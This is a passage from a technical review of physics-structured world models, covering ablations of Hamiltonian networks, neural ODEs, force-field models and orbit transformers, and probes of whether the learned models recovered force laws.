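An ablation changes one component of a model and keeps the rest fixed, so it can show which component produced an advantage. Many of the ablations below test only new starting conditions and longer rollouts of a familiar system. Fewer test new numbers of objects or changed physical laws, and the components that help in those tests are not always the ones that help on a familiar system.

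### Four biases in one network

A Hamiltonian network, which derives motion from a learned energy, combines four inductive biases that Gruver and colleagues set out to separate:

- The network gives rates of change instead of the next state.
- Positions change only through velocities (second-order structure), at least in versions that split the energy into a kinetic and a potential part.
- The motion conserves the learned energy.
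- The motion is *symplectic*. For a single pendulum, this means that a patch of starting states keeps its area as it moves through the plane of position and momentum.

They trained models on frictionless pendulums with several rigid or springy links, then scored rollouts 20 times as long as those in training.

If energy conservation explained the success of Hamiltonian networks, they should keep the true energy steadier than a neural ODE with the same rollout error. They did not. Energy violation rose with rollout error along the same line for both kinds of model. A bound from the paper helps to explain this. If the learned rates of change are never off by more than $\delta$, the true energy $H$ changes over a rollout of length $T$ by at most

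$$|H(\hat z_T)-H(\hat z_0)|\le T\,\delta\,\max\|\nabla H\|.$$

With $\delta=0.001$ and an energy slope of at most 5, the energy is off by at most 0.5 after 100 units of time. The same bound applies whether or not the model is Hamiltonian, and in the experiments the energy error grew roughly in proportion to time for both kinds of model.

A model can also conserve the wrong quantity. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) describes a method that searches recorded trajectories for a quantity that stays constant. Without a training term that ties this quantity to the true energy at the start, the search collapsed, because many quantities besides the physical energy satisfy the conservation objective.

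To test symplecticity, Gruver and colleagues added a penalty to a plain neural ODE. For one position and one momentum, with learned rates $\dot q=a(q,p)$ and $\dot p=b(q,p)$, the motion is symplectic exactly when

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial q}+\frac{\partial b}{\partial p}=0,$$

and the penalty grows with the square of the left-hand side. Rates that satisfy the condition everywhere always come from some energy function, so the penalty pushes the neural ODE towards Hamiltonian motion without making it output an energy. Even at the best penalty strength, rollouts hardly improved. On systems with more than a couple of moving parts, the more nearly symplectic models tended to predict worse.

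Adding second-order structure to a neural ODE, by fixing $\dot q=v$, brought its accuracy close to the Hamiltonian network's on many systems. Removing that structure from the Hamiltonian network, by having a single network output the whole energy, made its predictions much worse. Most of the advantage that people had credited to energy conservation therefore came from the simpler rule that velocity is the rate of change of position, which also holds for systems with friction.

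Gruver and colleagues write that adding this rule always helps a neural ODE, but their results on two of the extra systems in the appendix contradict this. The plain neural ODE beat both the second-order version and the Hamiltonian network on a pendulum near magnets and on a rotor. They suspect that Hamiltonian networks are hard to train on such systems, but that would not explain why the second-order neural ODE also did worse than the plain one.

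### When energy is easier to learn than acceleration

Second-order structure did not close the gap on systems described by angles. A pendulum with two rigid links shows why. If all masses and lengths are 1 and $\Delta=\theta_1-\theta_2$ is the difference between the two angles, the upper link accelerates at

$$\ddot\theta_1=\frac{-2g\sin\theta_1+g\sin\theta_2\cos\Delta-\dot\theta_1^2\sin\Delta\cos\Delta-\dot\theta_2^2\sin\Delta}{2-\cos^2\Delta}.$$

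A second-order neural ODE has to approximate this function of four variables, and a similar one for the lower link. A Hamiltonian network only has to learn a potential energy, $-2g\cos\theta_1-g\cos\theta_2$, and an inverse mass matrix that depends on $\Delta$, because the equations of motion follow from these by differentiation. For spring pendulums in ordinary $x$ and $y$ coordinates, the energy and the acceleration are about equally complicated, and the gap disappeared. So learning the energy helped because it was the simpler function, not because the model conserved it.

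Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, ran a more closely matched test. Their models infer the positions and velocities of pendulums and springs from two images, then predict 400 steps. One version learns an energy and the other an unrestricted acceleration. Both have second-order structure, the same training labels and the same Runge-Kutta integrator. When the researchers trained both to predict the next state, the energy version compared with the acceleration version as follows:

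| System | Position error | Energy error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pendulum | 17% lower | 47 times lower |
| Spring | Within 0.03% | 6.4 times lower |
| Damped pendulum | Nearly equal | 5.9 times lower |
| Double pendulum | 3.6% lower | 1.5 times higher |

The position errors support Gruver and colleagues, since adding an energy function reduces them little once a model has second-order structure. But the spring result does not match their finding about energy error, which differed more than sixfold between two models with almost the same position error.

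The equations suggest that this is because an unrestricted acceleration can depend on velocity, so a small error in it can remove energy on every swing, as friction does, or add energy on every swing. In the energy version of the spring, the force depends only on position, so an error that adds energy on the way out removes the same amount on the way back. Christou and colleagues also supplied the correct formula for kinetic energy, so only the potential energy could be wrong.

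A separate set of runs compared the complete structured model with a transition decoder that receives the same images. The decoder's angle error on the simple pendulum was 0.88 radians, and the structured model's was 0.22. The unrestricted acceleration model reached 0.26 in the matched test, so most of that improvement doesn't seem to require an energy function. The structured model also remained more accurate than the decoder when the pendulum changed, though its own predictions got worse. With a longer rod, its acceleration error on the damped pendulum rose from 0.41 to 2.74 rad/s², while the decoder's stayed near 10. The structured model did not receive the new rod length as an input, so it could not adjust for it.

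### Swapping the dynamics inside one image model

Gruver and colleagues gave their models true positions and velocities, but Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021), in *Which priors matter?*, tested models that had to find their own coordinates from images. They kept the same image encoder and decoder and changed only the dynamics module between them. Each model saw five images and learned to reconstruct the next 60. The 17 datasets included springs, pendulums, orbiting bodies, molecules and a camera moving around a room, with 50,000 training trajectories for each. The score was the share of a long rollout (256 to 1,000 steps) completed before the predicted images diverged from the true ones.

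They also tested standard recurrent networks as baselines, which did poorly. The other modules had these average ranks across the datasets, where a lower rank is better:

| Dynamics module | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Neural ODE, trained forwards and backwards in time | 2.47 |
| Neural ODE, trained forwards only | 2.88 |
| Discrete steps, network outputs a change to the state | 3.00 |
| Hamiltonian and Lagrangian modules | 4.18 and 4.47 |
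| Discrete steps, network outputs the new state | 5.65 |

A Lagrangian network also derives motion from learned energies, but uses velocities instead of momenta. On two orbiting bodies, the neural ODE stayed accurate for the entire rollout, while the two energy-based modules were accurate for about a third of it.

Botev and colleagues conclude that continuous time and reversibility are the most useful biases, but in their rankings, having the network output a change instead of a whole new state helped much more than continuous time did. It improved the average rank by 2.65, whereas replacing discrete steps with a neural ODE improved it by only 0.12. The Neural Physics Engine also predicts changes in velocity rather than new velocities.

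Botev and colleagues leave the weak results of the energy-based modules as an open problem. One possible explanation is that the encoder has to find coordinates in which the motion follows from an energy of the assumed form, which is harder than finding any coordinates that allow prediction. Second-order structure did not guarantee an advantage here either, since the Lagrangian module has it. Gruver and colleagues' result may depend on having true positions and velocities, for which the rule $\dot q=v$ is known to be correct.

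### Removing integration from Neural Force Field

Neither set of experiments adds objects to a scene. Li and colleagues did so in their ablations of Neural Force Field, which use the N-body task. One ablation also addresses the question of whether the model's advantage comes from its small steps or from the form of its update. They replaced the force and its integration with an interaction network that decodes the next state at the same step size of 0.005. The errors (RMSE) were:

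| Version | Training | Within-scenario | Cross-scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force, step 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.097 | 1.226 |
| Force, step 0.005 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 1.251 |
| No integration, step 0.005 | 0.044 | 0.354 | 3.518 |
| Plain force network | 0.056 | 0.120 | 1.347 |

The fair comparison is between the two versions with a step of 0.005. Without integration, the training error is less than half as large, but the error on new scenarios is 2.8 times as large, so choosing a model by its training error would select the one that transfers worst. The error is also about three times as large on new trajectories of familiar types, so the decoder overfits even when the number of bodies stays the same.

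Step size matters too, but less consistently. The interaction network in the main comparison, which presumably jumps from frame to frame, had a cross-scenario error of 6.942. Switching to small steps would roughly halve that error but raise the within-scenario error from 0.200 to 0.354.

This ablation removes more than the integrator. An interaction network also passes the summed effects of an object's neighbours through a nonlinear decoder, so the version without integration loses the rule that forces add up. In the appendix, a graph neural ODE that integrates its predictions still had a cross-scenario error of 3.920. As with SEGNO, integration alone was not enough. Separating the remaining explanations would require testing a decoder that adds up one velocity change per neighbour without passing the sum through another network.

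In another ablation, a plain network replaced the operator network, the part of Neural Force Field that computes features for the two objects separately and multiplies them. This raised the cross-scenario error from 1.226 to 1.347. The standard error of the second figure is 0.128, larger than the difference, so there is no clear evidence that multiplying the features improves transfer.

### Finer integration does not always transfer better

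Li and colleagues also state that higher integration precision consistently improves performance. Their own results support this on familiar scenes but not on new ones:

| Integrator | Relative cost | Within-scenario | Cross-scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 | 0.120 | 1.251 |
| Midpoint | 2 | 0.097 | 1.736 |
| Heun, third order | 3 | 0.096 | 1.489 |
| Runge-Kutta, fourth order | 4 | 0.094 | 1.292 |
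| Adaptive, loosest tolerance | 0.28 | 0.095 | 1.712 |
| Adaptive, tightest tolerance | 1.07 | 0.095 | 1.556 |

Euler's method is the crudest of the integrators tested and the least accurate on familiar scenes, but it has the lowest cross-scenario error. Its lead over fourth-order Runge-Kutta could be due to chance, but its lead over the midpoint method is not small compared with the reported standard errors. The appendix also reports that Euler's method does best across scenarios, in contrast to the claim in the main text. Shrinking the Euler step from 0.005 to 0.001 lowered the cross-scenario error by only 0.025, about one standard error.

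Among the methods other than Euler's, greater precision tends to help. The error falls from midpoint to Heun to Runge-Kutta, and it is lower at the tightest adaptive tolerance than at the loosest. It is unclear why Euler's method is an exception, though chance differences between training runs may contribute. If numerical error were the main obstacle to transfer, Euler's method should have done worst. The main obstacle is more likely that the learned force has to be right for larger orbits and more bodies than the training data contain, so a better integrator cannot correct it.

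### Supplying the form and learning the content

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed ablations of how a model responds to a changed physical parameter. They supply the general form of the equations and train networks to fill in the rest. The state $z$ changes at the rate

$$\dot z=L(z)\,\nabla E(z)-\sigma P^{\top}Pz+B(z)\,u,\qquad \sigma\ge0.$$

$E$ is a learned energy. $L$ is a supplied matrix that equals minus its transpose, which makes the first term conserve $E$, as in Hamilton's equations. $P$ picks out the coordinates that can lose energy, and $\sigma$ is the learned rate of loss. The model computes $\sigma$ as a square, so the term containing it (the *port*) can only damp the motion. The last term describes a known external drive $u$. The researchers also restrict the learned energy so that it keeps rising far from the training data.

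A physical parameter $\theta$ that may change in a test, such as charge or gravity, enters through another supplied formula,

$$G(z;\theta)=\theta\,g(z)+h(z),$$

where the networks learn $g$ and $h$. Models that separate a parameter in this way are called *factored*. Once $g$ and $h$ are accurate, the formula gives the correct response to any value of $\theta$, provided that the true law has this form and the new motion stays among states where the networks are accurate.

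The test systems are charged particles exchanging energy with electromagnetic waves in a ring-shaped cavity, charged particles on a two-dimensional grid, and shallow water. All models have roughly 8,000 to 12,000 parameters and learn only to predict the next step. Four controls show what each piece of structure contributes:

- The *unstructured baseline* has about as many parameters as the structured model but no built-in physics.
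- The *non-factored control* keeps local interactions but passes the changed parameter through an unrestricted network.
- The *sign-free port* lets the loss rate become negative, so that the model can also gain energy.
- The *oracle* receives the changed physics directly, or trains on it, which shows whether a model of this kind can learn the new behaviour at all.

The main results were:

| Test | Structured | Unstructured | Non-factored |
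|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite charge, cavity: successful runs | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Opposite charge, grid: successful runs | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gravity 1.5 after training at 1.0, water: error | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2,500 | 1.06 |
| Bounded for 50,000 steps, cavity: successful runs | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The error for gravity is the squared error divided by the variance of the true motion. A value near 1 means the prediction is about as accurate as always predicting the mean.

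Success with the opposite charge is partly built in, because the model makes the force proportional to the charge. Reversing the charge therefore reverses the force, whatever the network has learned. The test checks whether the learned part remains accurate along the new paths. In the cavity, every training orbit turned the same way, and the controls usually kept predicting that direction after the charge was reversed.

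A model that transfers well can also still predict paths inaccurately. When Wang and colleagues doubled the charge in the cavity, the structured model had an error of 0.45 after 1,000 steps, nearly half the variance of the motion. An oracle model trained at the doubled charge did only slightly better, so most of this error comes from the difficulty of the system rather than the new charge. The structured model also transferred well when the loss rate changed from 0.5 in training to 0.25 in the test.

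The models needed less built-in structure to handle new combinations of charges than to handle new charge values. When a scene on the grid mixed positive and negative charges that the models had seen separately, the factored model predicted the correct direction of motion in 98 percent of cases, the non-factored control in 90 percent, and the unstructured baseline in 47 percent. Local rules that apply to every particle were nearly enough for these new combinations, but they did not help with a charge outside the training range.

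Changing a parameter for which the model had no formula produced large errors. They rose to 111 times their usual level when the researchers changed the width of the particles in the cavity, 7 times when they changed it on the grid, and about a billion times when they changed the exponent in the water's pressure law. The sevenfold rise fell short of the tenfold threshold the researchers had set in advance. The oracles succeeded in all three cases. Wang and colleagues call these failures "refusals", but the models still output a trajectory, and nothing in it shows that it is wrong.

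### Stability and transfer need different structure

Wang and colleagues ran the cavity model for 50,000 steps, 100 times the length of a training episode. With an unrestricted learned energy, the model fitted the training data and handled the opposite charge, but every long rollout diverged. Making the energy rise far from the training data kept the rollouts bounded.

The non-factored control had the same restriction and still diverged in four of five runs. It learned the field's force on a particle separately from the particle's effect on the field. In the true physics, the energy one side gains equals the energy the other loses, but in the control the two did not quite match, and the small surplus built up with every step. By contrast, the non-factored water model kept the energy exchange consistent and put only gravity through an unrestricted network. It stayed bounded but failed the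 gravity test.

The same four researchers tested this split more directly in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*. They trained models on three bodies that attract each other, then reversed the sign of gravity so that the bodies repelled each other:

| Structure | Relative energy error after 2,000 steps | Follows the repulsive law? |
|---|---|---|
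| Neither | Over 10,000 | No |
| Energy conservation | 3.9 | No |
| Factored gravity | Over 10,000 | Yes |
| Both | 1.7 | Yes |

Each ingredient fixed only one of the two failures. Without factoring, training on more data from the attractive world increased the error under repulsion, from 0.76 with 32 trajectories to 2.67 with 512. An unstructured model trained on both attraction and repulsion learned the right response, so varied data can replace factoring when available. But that model still diverged on long rollouts.

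These results seem to conflict with Gruver and colleagues' finding that conservation explains little. Rollout length may account for part of the difference, since Gruver and colleagues stopped at 20 times the training length and the three-body rollouts ran to 100 times. In the three-body experiments, a well-tuned neural ODE had a smaller energy error than the conserving model after 100 steps (0.08 against 0.40). By 500 steps, the neural ODE's error was in the hundreds or thousands, while the conserving model's was 2.7.

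The three-body comparison changed both the model and the integrator, so conservation may not explain all of the improvement. An energy error of 1.7 is also 170 percent of the initial energy. The rollout is "stable" only in the sense that it stays finite, and the predicted paths can be far from the true ones.

### When the built-in structure is wrong

A system with friction has no conserved energy, so a plain Hamiltonian network cannot fit it exactly, no matter how much data it is trained on. A damped pendulum spirals towards the same resting point from every nearby starting state. A continuous energy that stayed constant along every spiral would have the same value throughout that region, so its slope would be zero and the network would predict no motion.

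In Gruver and colleagues' experiments on pendulums with drag, plain Hamiltonian networks fitted the data poorly. A port-Hamiltonian model, which adds a friction term, did well, and a second-order neural ODE nearly matched it with far fewer parameters and less computation.

Hamiltonian structure also hurt performance on simulated walking and hopping robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where motors add energy and feet hit the ground. Gruver and colleagues trained models on 40,000 sequences of three states each and tested them on 200-step rollouts. Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, mainly because they could not fit the training data. The second-order neural ODE did best. It makes the weakest physical assumption of the structured models, and that assumption still holds with motors and ground contact.

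Reversibility can also be a wrong assumption. On springs with friction, varied colours and varied masses, Botev and colleagues' neural ODE stayed accurate for 98 percent of the rollout when trained only forwards in time, but for 26 percent when trained in both directions. Friction does not always cancel the benefit of training in both directions, however, since it still helped on damped single pendulums.

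A constraint that is usually right can make a model less accurate on a system that violates it. When Wang and colleagues trained the sign-free port on a system without friction, it learned a slightly negative loss rate in three of five runs, which would slowly create energy. The one-way port prevents this. But when a system did gain energy through that channel, the one-way port could only set the rate to zero, while the sign-free port followed the growth to within about 1 percent of the energy.

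Modellers can detect some wrong assumptions during training. Wang and colleagues fitted an energy with a roughly quadratic shape to oscillators with and without a fourth-power term in their true energy. The structured model fitted 42 times better than a generic network of equal size when the term was absent, but 213 times worse when it was strong. A modeller who trains both models can notice when the structured one fits worse and reconsider its structure.

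This check can miss errors. Dry friction between solid surfaces has nearly the same strength at any sliding speed, but the supplied port makes friction proportional to speed. An automatic procedure for choosing among the supplied forms still selected the port. The generic network fitted only 2.2 times better, well below the tenfold gap needed to flag a problem.

Mistakes are hardest to notice when they barely affect the training fit. In one experiment in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, the true force was proportional to $G^2$, but the model used a force proportional to $G$. Its error on the training range was 0.014, close to the 0.010 of a model with the correct power. Reversing the sign of $G$ left the true force unchanged, but the model predicted that the force would reverse. Its error rose to 0.343, compared with 0.022 for the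 correct model. A single recording with negative $G$ would have exposed the mistake, even though more data with positive $G$ might never have done so.

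## Probes of trained models: whether accurate predictors have learned the force law

A wrong force law can closely fit familiar scenes, so low prediction error on those scenes is weak evidence that a model has learned the right one. Researchers look for better evidence by *probing* trained models. They read physical quantities from a network's internal activity, train the network on a new task to see how it generalizes, or change its input and measure the response.

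Many of these probes use planetary orbits, because a model can predict orbits well without learning anything about force. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to work out where a planet goes next. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force. The force law is more useful for transfer because it still holds when a third heavy body is added and the orbits are no longer ellipses.

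### Testing how a model generalizes from a few labels

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, introduced the *inductive bias probe*. It relies on *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model a little further on new data. The way a fine-tuned model generalizes from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. The probe has four steps:

1. Invent a small dataset whose labels depend only on the physical state. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
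2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model on that dataset.
3. Record the copy's outputs for new inputs.
4. Repeat with many invented datasets, and check which inputs consistently receive similar outputs.

Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the output for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. In the orbit experiment, the similarity of two inputs is minus the average squared difference between their outputs:

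$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big].$$

If two recordings, one weekly and one half-yearly, end with the same masses, positions and velocities, they share the same final state even though they look different. A model that generalizes from the state therefore gives both the same output after every round of fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues measure how similar the model's outputs are for different recordings, and compare the results with those of an *oracle*, a simple learner that receives the true state.

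### Accurate orbits, inaccurate forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded 1,000 positions per system. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and gave each bin its own token, which produced 20 billion tokens in total. They then trained a transformer on these data to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million parameters, about the size of the language model GPT-2.

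The model predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. Compared with a baseline that repeats the last position, its squared error was about 6,000 times lower one step ahead and about 1,000 times lower 100 steps ahead. But when the probe fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 invented datasets of 100 examples each, the copies often produced similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar states.

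The researchers then tested the force directly. They fine-tuned the model on 1 percent of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and ran a *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Instead of Newton's law, $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$, the search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, for example

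$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)).$$

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. The oracle's predictions led to Newton's law in all five samples.

Symbolic regression always fits a formula to the predicted forces, even when they are scattered. The five different formulas are good evidence that the model's predictions follow no single accurate law, but not that the network contains five strange laws.

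The oracle also has the advantage of receiving the masses. As in the N-body task, an orbiting body's own mass hardly affects its path. Two planets on identical orbits can therefore experience forces that differ 10,000-fold over the range of masses in these simulations, and their positions can't reveal the difference. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. They gave the model two labelled forces from every test system, so that only the distance was left to vary within a system. In the force-vector test they rescaled the forces in each system, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their paths reveal both masses. Hidden masses don't explain the whole failure, because the search still returned $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$ for this model, a force that weakens with distance but isn't Newton's.

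In a small test, three large language models from 2025 also made mostly poor force predictions. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a network can predict well without representing the underlying state. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from earlier moves, then fine-tuned them to output the board. The predicted boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. Training on next moves rewards a network for distinguishing boards only when the difference affects the next move. Similarly, training on next positions doesn't reward a network for representing a force if it can predict the orbit some other way.

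Built-in structure can change this outcome. Vafa and colleagues point to Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a graph network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

### Better forecasts without better forces

If learning the force were the main route to good forecasts, models that forecast better should also learn forces more easily. Christou and colleagues trained several versions of an orbit transformer, again with 7,000 bins per coordinate, and measured both abilities. To test force learning, they fine-tuned each version on 25 labelled forces per orbit and scored the direction of its predicted forces, where 1 means always the right direction and 0 means no relation on average.

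| Version | Forecast error (AU²) | Force direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Also trained to output angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Also trained to output force | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| Positions relative to the star | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative positions, plus a penalty for erratic internal changes | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Relative positions, plus a module for pairs of bodies | 0.06 | 0.25 |

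The version that forecasts best has the lowest force score, and training on force labels made forecasts worse on average. The forecast errors are averages over three training runs and vary a lot between runs, especially for the plain and force-trained versions, while the force scores come from a single run. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but it shows no tendency for force scores to rise with forecast accuracy.

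In a stricter test, Christou and colleagues froze four of the networks and trained only a linear readout of acceleration. The readout recovered almost no information about acceleration, even though the networks could forecast orbits. Its error was 0.987 to 0.994, on a scale where always predicting zero acceleration scores 1.

### Seven thousand unrelated places

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure that Vafa and colleagues found. (This is not the SEGNO team.) They identified three inductive biases that the orbit transformer lacked and tested a remedy for each.

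The transformer lacks *spatial smoothness* because each bin is a separate token. Neighbouring bins are only 0.014 AU apart, but each starts training with its own random embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so bin 3,500 is initially no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours, and unless it does, it cannot compute distances or an inverse-square force.

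Liu and colleagues used a *linear probe* to measure how much of the map the network had learned. The probe looks for a weighted sum of the network's internal values that reproduces a known quantity, and its score, $R^2$, is the share of that quantity's variation it captures. A perfect map would score 1, and the published orbit model scored about 0.86 for both coordinates. Coordinates spread evenly over 100 AU have a standard deviation of about 29 AU, so missing 14 percent of the variation means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When the researchers used the probe to read positions along a circular orbit, the positions formed four fuzzy clouds.

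Losing the information about which values are close together does more harm than rounding. Christou and colleagues found that rounding alone, with the same bin width, adds only about 0.00003 AU² to the squared error, far less than the error of any model in the table.

Liu and colleagues then measured how the map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$. They used a simpler task, predicting sine waves, with small transformers. Their results fit the formula

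$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

With 10,000 tokens, the formula gives a map error $1-R^2$ of about 0.13 for 1,024 bins and 0.008 for 128 bins. With more bins, each is visited less often, so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Longer embeddings helped only up to about eight dimensions.

The formula gets the direction right but greatly underestimates the orbit model's map error. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about one in ten million, but the actual error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to at most about 100,000 tokens and found in larger runs that improvement slows markedly once data are plentiful. Cutting the bins from 7,000 to 128 still helped a great deal in those larger runs.

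### Training with noise

A model can avoid the missing map by taking coordinates as ordinary numbers and predicting the next ones by regression. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that regression did worse because its errors grew as it predicted more steps. Their regression model was accurate for the first few steps, but the predicted planet eventually fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

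Their remedy is to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

$$L=\sum_i\big\|\,r_{i+1}-f_\theta(r_i+\sigma\epsilon_i,\dots,r_0+\sigma\epsilon_0)\big\|^2.$$

Here $r_i$ is the position at step $i$, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The model thus learns to return to the right path from slightly wrong inputs, as it must when its own predictions become its inputs. In the error-growth formula, this corresponds to a lower growth rate for old errors. A noise level of 0.1 worked best for orbits with an average radius of 0.5 to 2. With less noise the predictions still drifted, and with more the noise obscured the signal.

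Regression beat classification into tokens at every training-set size when noise and bin count were each tuned. Without noise, regression could lose to tokens when data were plentiful, as they were for Vafa and colleagues. The earlier advantage of tokens therefore came at least partly from comparing them with regression models that had no noise to protect them against drift.

### Two past positions or a hundred

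Even with good coordinates and noise, the model did not learn forces. That changed when Liu and colleagues shortened its *context*, the number of past positions it receives. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's second law gives

$$r_{t+1}\approx2r_t-r_{t-1}+\Delta t^2\,a(r_t),$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. The two latest positions are enough to predict the next one, provided that the model can compute $a$. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it.

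The linear probes showed this difference:

| Past positions | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Intermediate contexts gave intermediate results. The same architecture, trained on the same orbits, can therefore learn a force-like or an ellipse-like solution depending on how much of the past it is given. Limiting the context to two positions is a mild form of the second-order structure in Neural Force Field. It prevents the network from fitting a curve to a long history, but doesn't require it to output a force.

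The long context nevertheless gave more accurate forecasts, and a rough calculation suggests why. If each of the two positions carries noise of 0.1, the term $2r_t-r_{t-1}$ has an error of about 0.22. At a distance of 1, with the paper's time step of 0.2 and gravitational strength of 1, the acceleration term is only 0.04. The error is therefore more than five times as large as the force's contribution, whereas fitting an ellipse to a hundred points averages out most of the noise. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based solution to generalize better to radically new situations, but their experiments don't test this, because the test orbits are of the same kind as the training orbits.

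Limiting the context to two positions can reveal the force law in this dataset, but it also relies on every star having the same mass, so that position alone determines acceleration. In the original dataset, Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass tenfold. A planet with the same position and velocity curves more sharply around a heavier star, so the model would need at least a third position to infer the star's mass and predict the orbit accurately.

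### Discrete codes or continuous coordinates

The orbit experiments show a trade-off between representing positions as tokens and as continuous numbers. Tokens keep every prediction inside a fixed range, and choosing a token removes any error smaller than half a bin, which limits drift. But unordered tokens don't encode which positions are close together. Continuous numbers keep that information but need another way to limit drift.

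Agents that learn inside their own world models often do better with discrete codes. An ablation in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* replaced the agent's categorical codes with continuous Gaussian latents. The codes scored higher on 42 games, lower on 8 and the same on 5. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also mixes 1 percent uniform probability into the distribution over its codes so that no code has zero probability. Like PHYRE scores, game scores depend on more than the world model, so they are indirect evidence about the learned dynamics.

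In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) tested codes that keep nearby values close together. Their encoder rounds each latent value to one of a few evenly spaced levels, such as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the code for 0.5 is closer to 1 than to −1. Standard *one-hot* codes, which have a single 1 in a list of zeros, are all equally far apart. On simulated robot tasks, agents with the ordered codes learned from fewer interactions than otherwise similar agents with continuous latents. Agents failed to learn the tasks when the dynamics network received one-hot codes or plain index numbers instead.

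This suggests that the orbit transformer's problem was less that it used codes than that the codes had no order. But part of the gain came from random sampling, since Scannell and colleagues found that training by classification helped only when the model also sampled its next code at random during training. That exposes the model to imperfect inputs, much as Liu and colleagues' noise does. The model also isn't strictly discrete when it plans its actions, because it uses a probability-weighted average of the codes, which can fall between the levels.

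Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also doubt that the benefit comes from discreteness itself. Their world models with discrete codes accurately modeled more of the environment with less capacity, which they attribute to the codes being binary and mostly zero.

*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison of predictions, as opposed to agents' scores. The researchers built four world models, one for each combination of output type (categorical or continuous) and generation method (patch by patch or a whole frame at once). The main test is a small Pac-Man game on an 8-by-8 grid with three randomly moving ghosts. One token encodes each patch of four cells without loss. Because the rules are known, the researchers could count how many 64-step rollouts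 contained no illegal move.

All four models learned the walls, the pellets and the player's movement. They differed mainly on the ghosts, which the continuous models handled less reliably. After a fifth of the training, the patch-by-patch categorical model kept about 86 percent of its rollouts entirely legal by always choosing the most likely token. This tends to give legal moves but cannot reproduce the ghosts' randomness. When Parisot and colleagues instead compared the predicted probabilities of ghost positions with the true ones, both continuous models clearly beat the categorical model that generates whole frames.

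A grid world favours discrete codes because its true state is a list of cells, each with one of a few contents, whereas a ball or planet can be at any position. In a three-dimensional maze with bouncing spheres, the continuous models did worse than those using codes at first, but more training closed much of the gap. Parisot and colleagues also cite a study of driving videos in which continuous prediction did better than token prediction, though they argue that differences in image quality may explain part of the advantage.

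This evidence favours representing the motion of objects with continuous coordinates and protection against drift, or with codes that preserve order, over using thousands of unordered bins. None of these comparisons tests a changed force law, so they are better evidence about accuracy and stability than about transfer.

### Shaking a lamp by its ceiling

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested video models. These models output only images, not forces, so the researchers shook the ceiling from which a lamp hangs and measured how the lamp moved in the generated video. The ceiling follows the sideways motion of building floors in recorded earthquakes. Software tracks the lamp's horizontal and vertical position in every frame, with an average error below 2 millimetres.

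The lamp's true angle $\theta$ obeys

$$\ddot\theta+2\zeta\omega\dot\theta+\omega^2\sin\theta=-\frac{\ddot u}{L}\cos\theta,$$

where $\ddot u$ is the ceiling's acceleration, $L$ is the effective length of the lamp and rod, $\omega$ sets the natural rhythm and $\zeta$ is the damping. The researchers adapted six existing video generators with 5,206 simulated videos. They trained them only to generate matching video, with no penalty for breaking a physical law.

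They then looked for three effects that need an increasingly complete model of the physics. A lamp swings most when the ceiling moves at its natural rhythm. It also rises as it swings, because the rod is rigid: a lamp on a one-metre rod that moves 10 centimetres sideways rises by 5 millimetres. Finally, wide swings take longer. A release from 60 degrees has a period 7.1 percent longer than a release from 10 degrees. The rise and the effect of wide swings contribute little to the training videos, here measured relative to the squared sideways displacement of the swing:

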